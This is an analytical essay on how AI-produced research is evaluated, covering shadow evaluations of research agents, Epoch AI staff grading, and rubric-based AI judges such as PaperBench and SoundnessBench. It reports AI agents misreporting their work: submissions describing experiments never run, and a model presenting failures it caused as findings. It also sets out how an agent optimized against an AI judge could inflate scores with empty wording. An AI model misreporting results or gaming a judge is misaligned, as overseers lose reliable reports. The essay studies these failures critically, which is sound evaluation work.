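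People did more of the work on this paper. Intology's staff chose the general subject, made the figures, corrected small errors and checked all the results and code. They also wrote the replies to the reviewers, which can change a reviewer's mind. An earlier version had already passed review at an ICLR workshop. The ACL reviewers judged the combined work of Zochi and the staff, so their scores don't show how good Zochi's part was on its own.

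### What an acceptance shows if nobody reports the failures

A developer can submit many AI papers and announce only the successes. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, about the average at ACL, and the decisions are independent. With ten submissions, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

A much weaker system, whose papers each have a 5% chance of acceptance, would do about as well with 45 submissions. Writing more papers costs an AI developer little, and resubmitting a rejected paper gives it another chance, since a second committee often reaches a different decision.

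Selective reporting also makes an acceptance weaker evidence that a system is good. Each paper from a good system might have a 50% chance of acceptance, and each paper from a poor one a 10% chance. If each developer announces a single submission in advance, the good system is five times as likely to succeed. If each instead submits ten papers without announcing them and reports only acceptances, the good system has at least one paper accepted 99.9% of the time and the poor one 65% of the time, so the good system is only about one and a half times as likely to produce an announcement.

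Neither company appears to have hidden rejections in this way. Sakana AI reported all three results, and Intology said it had submitted only one paper. But both companies selected papers before submitting them. People at Sakana AI picked the most promising papers, and Intology submitted its paper because it considered the contribution worth publishing. The results therefore don't show how good the systems' average papers are.

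Developers could largely solve this problem by registering the number of papers, the selection rule and the venue in advance. Sakana AI's arrangement with the workshop did some of this. But registration would not make the reviews more thorough. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. A reviewer with a few hours and no specialist knowledge may not discover that an AI system's result is wrong or already known.

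### Giving an agent the question from an unpublished paper

Kirgis and colleagues call their alternative a shadow evaluation. An AI agent receives the main question of a paper that is not yet public and writes its own paper on it. The original authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the original paper's findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

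The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One team included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute. They asked whether researchers could separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Kirgis and colleagues call this team's submission the Personas paper.

The other team, which included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, wanted an alarm for AI models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data makes a model substantially less accurate, before anyone knows the correct answers for that data. The TabPFN paper, named after one such model, addresses this problem.

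The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, and separate credits for running experiments on GPUs. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running AI agents, and had full access to a computer and the web.

The agents could also get AI reviews of their drafts. One reviewer was set up within the system and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Three others were outside tools, one of which charged $60 for a review.

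The organizers intervened three times. They fixed a software bug, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. The last two changes probably helped the agents. Kirgis and colleagues had also made two trial runs without the model's reasoning mode. They thought those papers were too weak to send to the original authors, but they still reported the runs.

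### Why the authors rejected both papers

Africa drafted the review of the Personas paper and Nguyen that of the TabPFN paper.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |

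Africa thought the agent had hand-picked its five personality traits without a principled reason, and noted that its results did not hold with ten traits. He also found its main measure potentially circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it, so a model could score well by copying the vocabulary. In the agent's own results, changing the weights worked no better, in a fair comparison, than an existing method that adjusts a model's internal activity.

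The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none made a good alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent recommended a simpler alarm instead, but Nguyen thought it either repeated one published method or used part of another. The simpler alarm's accuracy score fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data, and guessing would score 0.5.

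Both reviewers complained that the writing made it hard to tell what mattered. Each paper also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected it without review.

The authors were impressed by the literature reviews, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Nguyen commended the honest account of limitations in the TabPFN paper. In the Personas paper, training gave a model the style of a misaligned AI without making it give very misaligned answers. Africa thought this result was significant because it went against what researchers would expect. The agents also ran hundreds of hours of GPU experiments and solved almost every technical problem without help.

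### What the collaborators had predicted

Before the main runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that the original authors would give an agent's paper a weak accept or better. Their median was 30%, but answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Asked what would cause a failure, seven of the twelve chose a lack of creativity and judgment. Nine of eleven expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, which proved too pessimistic about the engineering.

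The survey also included a moderate standard, and the collaborators' median estimate of the chance that an agent would meet it was 60%. An agent could do so by answering the question in a novel and defensible way, or by impressing the reviewer without producing an acceptable paper. Kirgis and colleagues report that some minor findings interested the original authors, but don't clearly say whether the agents met the standard. "Impressing the reviewer" leaves a lot of room for discretion, as the loosely worded forecasting questions did. Two of the reviewers, Africa and Voudouris, had already predicted in the survey how well the agents would do.

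### How the agents used their time

Members of the project team write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay, that the team spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs. Both agents began with ambitious ideas, tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and gave them up quickly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never changed direction after that.

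Neither agent responded well to criticism. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the built-in AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although the organizers had encouraged them to use it.

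Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, to check whether the choice of model or software explained the failures. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the earlier attempts by using a dataset with a real change in the data, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution.

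Kirgis and colleagues report no score from the original authors for this third paper, so the conclusion that it had the same faults is the project team's own. The team does include Stephan Rabanser, a coauthor of the original TabPFN paper, but he also helped run the project.

### Graders with an answer of their own

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Either fact could have lowered the scores. Africa's review includes a side comment, which he said he wouldn't put in a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent may have a good reason to answer a question differently from the original authors, and a conference reviewer would not mark it down for the difference.

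Expert knowledge can also make a result seem less valuable. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tested don't work. A reviewer without that experience might have learned something from the negative result. The assignment also left little room for a negative result, because it asked for a working alarm that exploited special features of these models. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure instead. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present its failure as a finding.

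However, most of the main objections don't depend on the graders' own approach. Any careful reader can see that a few failed attempts don't prove a task impossible. The built-in AI reviewer also objected that negative results for six hand-designed statistics did not rule out an advantage, and it noticed that the personality traits were hand-picked.

The severity of the verdicts is harder to check. The AI reviewer mostly gave a "Weak Reject", while the original authors gave a "Reject" and a "Strong Reject". Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer was too generous, but the original authors could have been too harsh. Only another expert's review could show which is right.

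Kirgis and colleagues concede that reviewing without blinding is not ideal, but say that both papers were unambiguously poor. They released the expert reviews, survey answers, logs and agents' files so that others could judge. When they published the study, however, they withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the TabPFN case, which had the lower score of the two, because the original TabPFN paper was not yet public.

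The project leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A poor result for the agents fits that view. The leaders recruited coauthors who did not all share their view, and they want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future studies.

Kirgis and colleagues describe a concurrent project by Ahmed and colleagues in the natural sciences, in which experts compare AI-written papers with published originals by other people. This avoids some of these problems because the graders have no answer of their own to defend. But since the originals are public, an AI system may have been trained on them or could find them online.

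### Two rejections and no good paper for comparison

Two papers are too few to estimate how often an agent would succeed. An agent with a 50% chance on each paper would fail both times a quarter of the time. NeurIPS rejected 74.4% of submissions in 2021, so it would have rejected both of two randomly chosen human papers about 55% of the time. The low scores and the detailed reasons are stronger evidence of poor work than the rejections alone.

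The test also included no good papers, so it can't show whether the graders could tell good from bad. This matters most for the AI reviewers, because Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case developers could use AI reviews to train better research agents. But a reviewer that rejected everything would also have agreed with the original authors on both papers, as Kirgis and colleagues recognize, so the test can't establish how accurate the AI reviews were.

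An organizer could easily test the AI reviewers by giving them the human authors' original papers in the same format. If they rejected those too, their rejections of the agents' papers would be weak evidence that the agents' work was poor. The human graders need a different comparison because they can't blindly review their own papers. An outside expert could review both the original and the agent's paper without being told who wrote which, although the agents' writing style might reveal it. Kirgis and colleagues report no such comparison, and no scores for the original papers from NeurIPS reviewers.

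### Disagreement over what the failures mean

Kirgis and colleagues describe one of the main failures as a lack of creative problem solving. Some of their coauthors see it as a failure of reasoning, or as "epistemic lock-in", where an agent commits to an early conclusion and can't abandon it. Some collaborators also thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the test without doing what its designers wanted. Kirgis and colleagues don't count it as reward hacking, because the agents did not hide or misrepresent their results.

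The coauthors had the same logs, so missing information doesn't explain their disagreement. The organizers could help settle part of it by giving a fresh agent the data and the criticisms but not the first agent's conclusions. If the fresh agent found a better approach, lock-in would be the more likely explanation, and if it had no new ideas either, a lack of creativity would be. The agents in the study could have started fresh subagents for this purpose but rarely did.

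A reader of the essay objected that the study tested a model and its software together, and that better software might handle time and criticism better. AI as Normal Technology agreed that evaluators should test the two together and pointed to the Codex run, which had many of the same faults. In the advance survey, however, eleven of the twelve collaborators thought stronger software would or might fix a failure to meet the moderate standard. Kirgis and colleagues also spent less time refining the Codex setup than the OpenClaw one.

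A further limitation is that the two rejections are evidence about agents from the middle of 2026, and companies have since released much stronger models. Even in August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. They planned more shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

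### Employees grading AI on their own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work, using the staff's usual standards. Epoch AI says the idea grew out of an earlier trial by one researcher, Anson Ho. Ho counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result. The models failed every task, and he would rather have rewritten one AI-written article from scratch than edited it.

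*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) extended this to some regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Rubrics listed what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Meeting 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over.

The same grades can support a much lower figure. Hong and colleagues write that staff would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it, so no task was completed to standard. The 65% may also come mainly from the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An output like that can meet many rubric items and still be misleading.

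*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, covered six models, whose work staff graded by hand. Again, no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of benchmarks. In the October tests, models had done better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that involve judgment. Similarly, the agents in the shadow evaluations handled the engineering well but made poor decisions about which ideas to pursue.

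Epoch AI's employees know better than outsiders what their work requires, but they are also judging whether a machine could replace them, which could make them strict. Still, they accept AI work that is good enough. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The shadow evaluations have no comparable case of graders passing an AI's work.

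Removing tasks that AI can do also lowers the average. If ten tasks average 65% and the organizers drop one that scored 100%, the other nine average 61%. A model that improves enough to do a task could therefore appear to get worse, unless the organizers also report how many tasks they have retired.

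## Rubrics and AI judges in place of expert readers

Epoch AI's staff graded each output by hand, which limits how many systems they can test. Other organizers have an expert write a rubric once for each task, and an AI judge then applies it to every submission. This saves the expert's time, but the score depends on whether the rubric includes what the expert would have cared about and whether the judge applies it as the expert would.

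### PaperBench's weighted tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an early version of this system, built at OpenAI. AI agents had to reproduce the results of 20 papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, writing all the code themselves. Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric that divides the reproduction into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in pass/fail items. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these items, which cover whether the code is correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

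Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors corrected it and clarified anything the paper left vague. This took several weeks per paper. The agents never saw the rubrics.

People graded partial reproductions of five papers item by item, and these grades became the gold labels for checking the AI judge. Grades from OpenAI's o3-mini matched 83% of the labels on average, compared with 48% for random grading. Using o3-mini cost about $66 per submission, while Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert would take 12 hours. They treated the human grades as perfect, so the test doesn't measure how often two experts would disagree about an item.

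The weights in a rubric tree can determine which of two submissions scores higher. Suppose a rubric has one branch for code and one for results. Submission X contains all the code but gets the wrong result. Submission Y omits the comparison with an older method but reproduces the main result.

| Branch | Item | Weight within branch | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | New method written correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
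| Code | Older method written correctly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Results | Experiment runs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Results | Main result matches the paper | 3 | 0 | 1 |

X scores 1 for code and 1/4 for results, while Y scores 1/2 and 1. If code has three times the weight of results, the totals are

X = (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) / 4 = 81%

Y = (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 63%

If results have three times the weight of code, X falls to 44% and Y rises to 88%. This reverses their ranking, even though the judge's verdict on every item stays the same.

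Leaving out rubric items has a similar effect. OpenAI's o1 model scored 24.4% on the full PaperBench benchmark, but 43.4% on a cheaper version that counts only the items about code. Other papers, including *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), have adopted the cheaper version, so two published "PaperBench" scores may measure different things.

### Grading research that nobody has done yet

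PaperBench's rubrics rely on a published result that the agent should reproduce. Newer benchmarks use other reference points. AIRS-Bench compares agents with the best published scores, and Terminal-Bench-Science uses tasks that scientists have already completed. MLR-Bench has no reference point and uses AI reviewers to score whole papers.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied PaperBench's rubric format to unanswered questions. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, contributed 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each paper, they proposed an unpublished follow-up and set the conditions it would have to meet. An agent received the paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, then had to do the research and write it up.

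The judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked three things:

- **Integrity:** the paper's claims match its code and records.
- **Completeness:** the agent has supplied all the required files.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

The judge graded each submission four times, and an item counted as passed if it passed in at least three of the four runs. A submission was valid only if it passed every item.

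None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check. The paper did not match the code in 90 submissions, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. The judge had the code and logs as well as the paper. An AI reviewer with only the paper could easily have missed these problems.

The score of zero depends partly on the all-or-nothing rule. GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best agent, passed 84% of the items specific to the follow-ups. If passing 90% of the items had been enough, 4 of its 15 papers would have met the scientists' conditions for success, instead of none.

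Requiring a submission to pass every item also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a perfect submission is graded on 50 items and the judge wrongly fails each one 2% of the time. The chance of passing them all is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. In a weighted average, the same mistakes would lower the score by about two points out of 100. Repeated grading helps only if the judge doesn't make the same mistake each time.

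Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge because its overall grades were more consistent than those of Claude Opus 5.5. Astra gave 87% of the 52 submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 58% for Opus. Opus was more consistent on individual items, but when its grade for an item changed, that item more often decided the overall grade.

### How closely the judge matched the scientists

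To test the pipeline, Lee and colleagues gave scientists three AI-written follow-ups to each of the scientists' own papers. The scientists knew that AI had written the follow-ups, but not which agent had written each one. For each follow-up, they said whether it achieved its goal, what major weaknesses they would raise as reviewers, and whether it came close to their original paper in quality and impact.

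Lee and colleagues split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one. For those it covered, they compared the AI judge's verdict with the scientist's. The last column below combines the two steps.

| Question | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Same verdict, if covered | Covered with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved the goal | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
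| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The pipeline thus worked well for the question the rubrics were designed to answer, but it reproduced only about half of the criticisms about quality and impact. Some of these criticisms would be difficult to turn into rubric items. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another wrote that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this second point, but the judge passed the paper on both because it compared its method with many others. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons but thought they didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

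None of the submissions met all the conditions, so the perfect agreement on the first question is little evidence that the judge would recognize a success. The test also starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it doesn't count cases where the judge objected to something the scientist considered fine. And because the scientists who judged the papers had also set the conditions, the result shows only that a rubric can preserve one person's standard. An expert who had no part in setting the conditions would have to grade the papers to show whether others share that standard.

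The test also included no papers by GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the judge favors its own work.

### AI judges without a detailed rubric

An AI judge without a task-specific rubric has to choose its own criteria. In the Stanford study and on TASTE, such judges did little better than chance at predicting researchers' preferences. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the narrower skill of judging whether a planned experiment would properly test its hypothesis.

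Ho and colleagues turned 1,099 submissions to the ICLR conference into proposals by removing the results. They took the gold labels from reviewers' soundness scores, keeping only papers on which reviewers largely agreed and leaving out those with middling scores. They gave 12 models either a standard instruction or a strict one, which told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

| Model and instruction | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
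|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 74% | 92% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 72% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 28% | 66% |

The strict instruction made the models harsher but, on average, no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The average of their accuracy on the two groups was 59% with the standard instruction and 58% with the strict one, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the strict instruction, Opus 4.6 improved but GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. An organizer could therefore greatly change a system's pass rate by rewording one sentence.

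The conference reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their soundness scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, with one researcher per proposal. Under the standard instruction, the models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

Such a judge is a poor filter when most proposals are bad. If 10 of 100 proposals are sound, the average model would approve about 9 of those 10 and 67 of the other 90, so 12% of the approved proposals would be sound. With the strict instruction, that share would rise to 17%, but the model would reject most of the sound proposals.

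The models did detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that clearly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

Models often give plausible reasons but poor scores, and they can list the right concerns without weighing them correctly. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) found that models' explanations of an idea's novelty closely matched experts', but the models' scores did not. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models on the same benchmark and found that they avoided the ends of the scale. In *SCHOLAREVAL* (2025), Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues built a tool that searches the literature before judging an idea, and it raised more of the experts' points than other AI systems did. Yet when Ho and colleagues used the tool's scores to filter proposals, it approved nearly all of them unless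 the pass mark was very high, and even then it approved 66% of the unsound ones.

### Inflated scores for novelty

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares research questions written by AI with questions from published papers. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 well-cited computer-science papers. Other models read the earlier work that a paper built on and proposed five questions. Two AI judges then scored the best of the five against the paper's question.

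When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the questions side by side, it rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the paper's in 79% of cases. That figure alone is weak evidence of a preference for AI questions, because that question was the best of five. A judge that scored all six questions at random, with no ties, would rank an AI question first 5/6 of the time, or 83%.

In a more informative blind test, two human experts and the judges compared 50 of GPT-5.5's best questions with those from the papers.

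| Grader | Preferred the AI question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the questions, but their overall preferences alone would produce 49% agreement by chance, so kappa is only about 0.21. For the two AI judges, kappa is about 0.09. So the experts agreed more on preferring the papers' questions in general than on which particular questions were better. They thought many AI questions copied the form of a research gap but were too narrow and too close to the earlier papers. Selection probably explains part of the contrast, because an AI judge had already scored the AI question in each pair highly.

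### Two AI reviewers and the same five papers

AI judges also disagree with one another about how good a paper is. In October 2026, Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* had two AI reviewers grade five papers that an AI agent had written. Each reviewer graded each paper twice on a 10-point scale. Gemini 4 Argon's grades averaged 5.4, and Muse Wonder's averaged 4.1.

Gemini's two scores for the same paper differed by only 0.4 points on average, and Muse's by 0.6. The 1.3-point gap between the reviewers is therefore mostly a stable difference in harshness, which more repetitions would not remove. If the pass mark were an average score of 5, Gemini would pass all five papers and Muse would pass none. Yet both reviewers gave the papers high marks for correctness and low marks for generality and clarity.

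An organizer could adjust for harshness by having both reviewers grade papers that already have trusted human scores. Fujimura's study included no human reviews, so it can't show which reviewer was closer to an expert's standard.

### Training a judge on scientists' ratings

An AI judge can also learn from experts' past verdicts instead of a rubric. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had written based on the scientists' own recent papers. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences.

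Three untrained AI judges from 2025 predicted these ratings poorly, with no correlation above 0.35. Noise in the ratings may explain part of the shortfall. If one scientist's rating has a reliability of 0.3, like a conference reviewer's, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only √0.3, or about 0.55, with it.

Bao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, to predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher. In biology, it was right on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for the probability of being true. The best untrained judge, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web, got 43%, 41% and 55% across all fields.

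Bao and colleagues point out that their model, which predicted one person's ratings of short hypotheses, beat the 61% rate at which conference reviewers put two papers in the same order. The 61% compares different people's opinions of whole papers, so beating it doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a reviewer.

The model also learns the scientists' biases. The scientists rated ideas as more feasible and more probable when the ideas resembled their own, so a judge trained on those ratings may mark down unfamiliar ideas. If a whole field used that judge, the bias would affect every proposal.

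### Training a judge on citations

Citations are much easier to collect than ratings. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained models to predict, from titles and abstracts, which paper in each pair had more citations. Their best model was right on 83% of test pairs, compared with 82% for GPT-5.4. It was also right on 83% of pairs from 2025, after the training period, and in 88% of pairs of ICLR papers it correctly predicted which had better review scores.

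The model has learned something about what researchers pay attention to, but it has also learned the bias of citations toward popular topics and quickly adopted methods. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss papers whose influence comes late. A title and abstract also reveal little about whether the experiments were sound.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model to propose ideas. The second model wrote several ideas at a time, and training reinforced those the judge preferred. Three other AI models compared the second model's ideas from before and after training, and a majority preferred the later ideas 81.5% of the time.

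Most of this improvement did not depend on learning from citations. Before its citation training, the same judge predicted citations correctly for only 58% of pairs, but when it supplied the reward, the new ideas still won 73.0% of the time with other AI judges. The ideas may be better, or the AI models may share preferences that experts don't. No experts graded the ideas and nobody carried them out, so the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

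### Why agreement can break down under optimization

Even a judge that usually agrees with experts becomes less reliable when developers use its scores to choose or train a system. Suppose each score is an idea's true quality plus an independent random error, with both normally distributed, and the scores correlate with quality at r. For an idea picked because of its high score, the expected result is

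true advantage = r² × apparent advantage

With r = 0.6, an idea that scores 4 points above average can be expected to be only about 1.4 points better than average. The top ideas score high partly because they are good and partly by chance. Choosing them still improves quality, but by much less than their scores suggest.

The more versions of an unsound proposal an agent submits, the more likely an AI judge is to approve one by mistake, as also happens with repeated submissions to conferences.

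Training an agent to maximize the judge's score can do more damage, because it changes the kind of work the judge grades. Suppose an agent has ten hours to write a paper. An hour of experiments adds one point to both the paper's quality and its score, while an hour spent making the paper sound original adds two points to its score and none to its quality. Human authors who write carefully may also run careful experiments, so the judge can agree well with experts on human papers. But an agent trained to maximize the score would spend all ten hours on wording, because that would earn 20 points instead of the 10 it would get from experiments, and the paper's quality would be zero.

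A high correlation on human papers can't rule this out, because few of those papers are polished but empty. The RQ-Bench experts complained about questions that merely copied the form of a research gap, which suggests the risk is real, though that study did not train a system against a judge.

Organizers can make a judge harder to exploit. PaperBench hides the rubric and reruns the code on a fresh machine, so an agent can't just paste in the expected results. Starace and colleagues, who built PaperBench, say they cannot rule out loopholes in its rubrics. *Into the Unknown*, unlike PaperBench, tells agents the conditions, which is fairer to them but gives developers a clearer target. The most direct safeguard is to have held-out experts regularly grade a sample of the optimized system's work. If the AI judge's scores keep rising and the experts' scores do not, the system is learning to raise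 the judge's scores without producing better work.

### Whether a rubric removes discretion

A rubric moves most of the discretion to the people who write its items and weights. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". In the small tree above, someone who cares most about working code and one who cares most about results would both have good reasons for their weights but would rank the two submissions in opposite orders.

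For *Into the Unknown*, scientists described each follow-up in two or three sentences, and Claude Opus 5 expanded these descriptions into detailed instructions and rubrics. The scientists then made 112 edits. One changed a requirement from success on a "vast majority" of five test functions to success on at least four. Another removed a criterion about computing speed that the model had added. Items that nobody edited may partly reflect what the model treated as important, even though a scientist approved them.

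The disagreement over how a paper used earlier work shows that the judge still has some discretion. More detailed rubric items would reduce that discretion, but the rubric's writer would have to decide more in advance.

Leaving the judgment calls to the rubric writer still has advantages. The writer makes them before seeing any submissions, applies the same ones to every system, and can publish them for others to challenge. An organizer can also measure how much they matter by having a second expert write a rubric for the same task and grading the same submissions with both rubrics.
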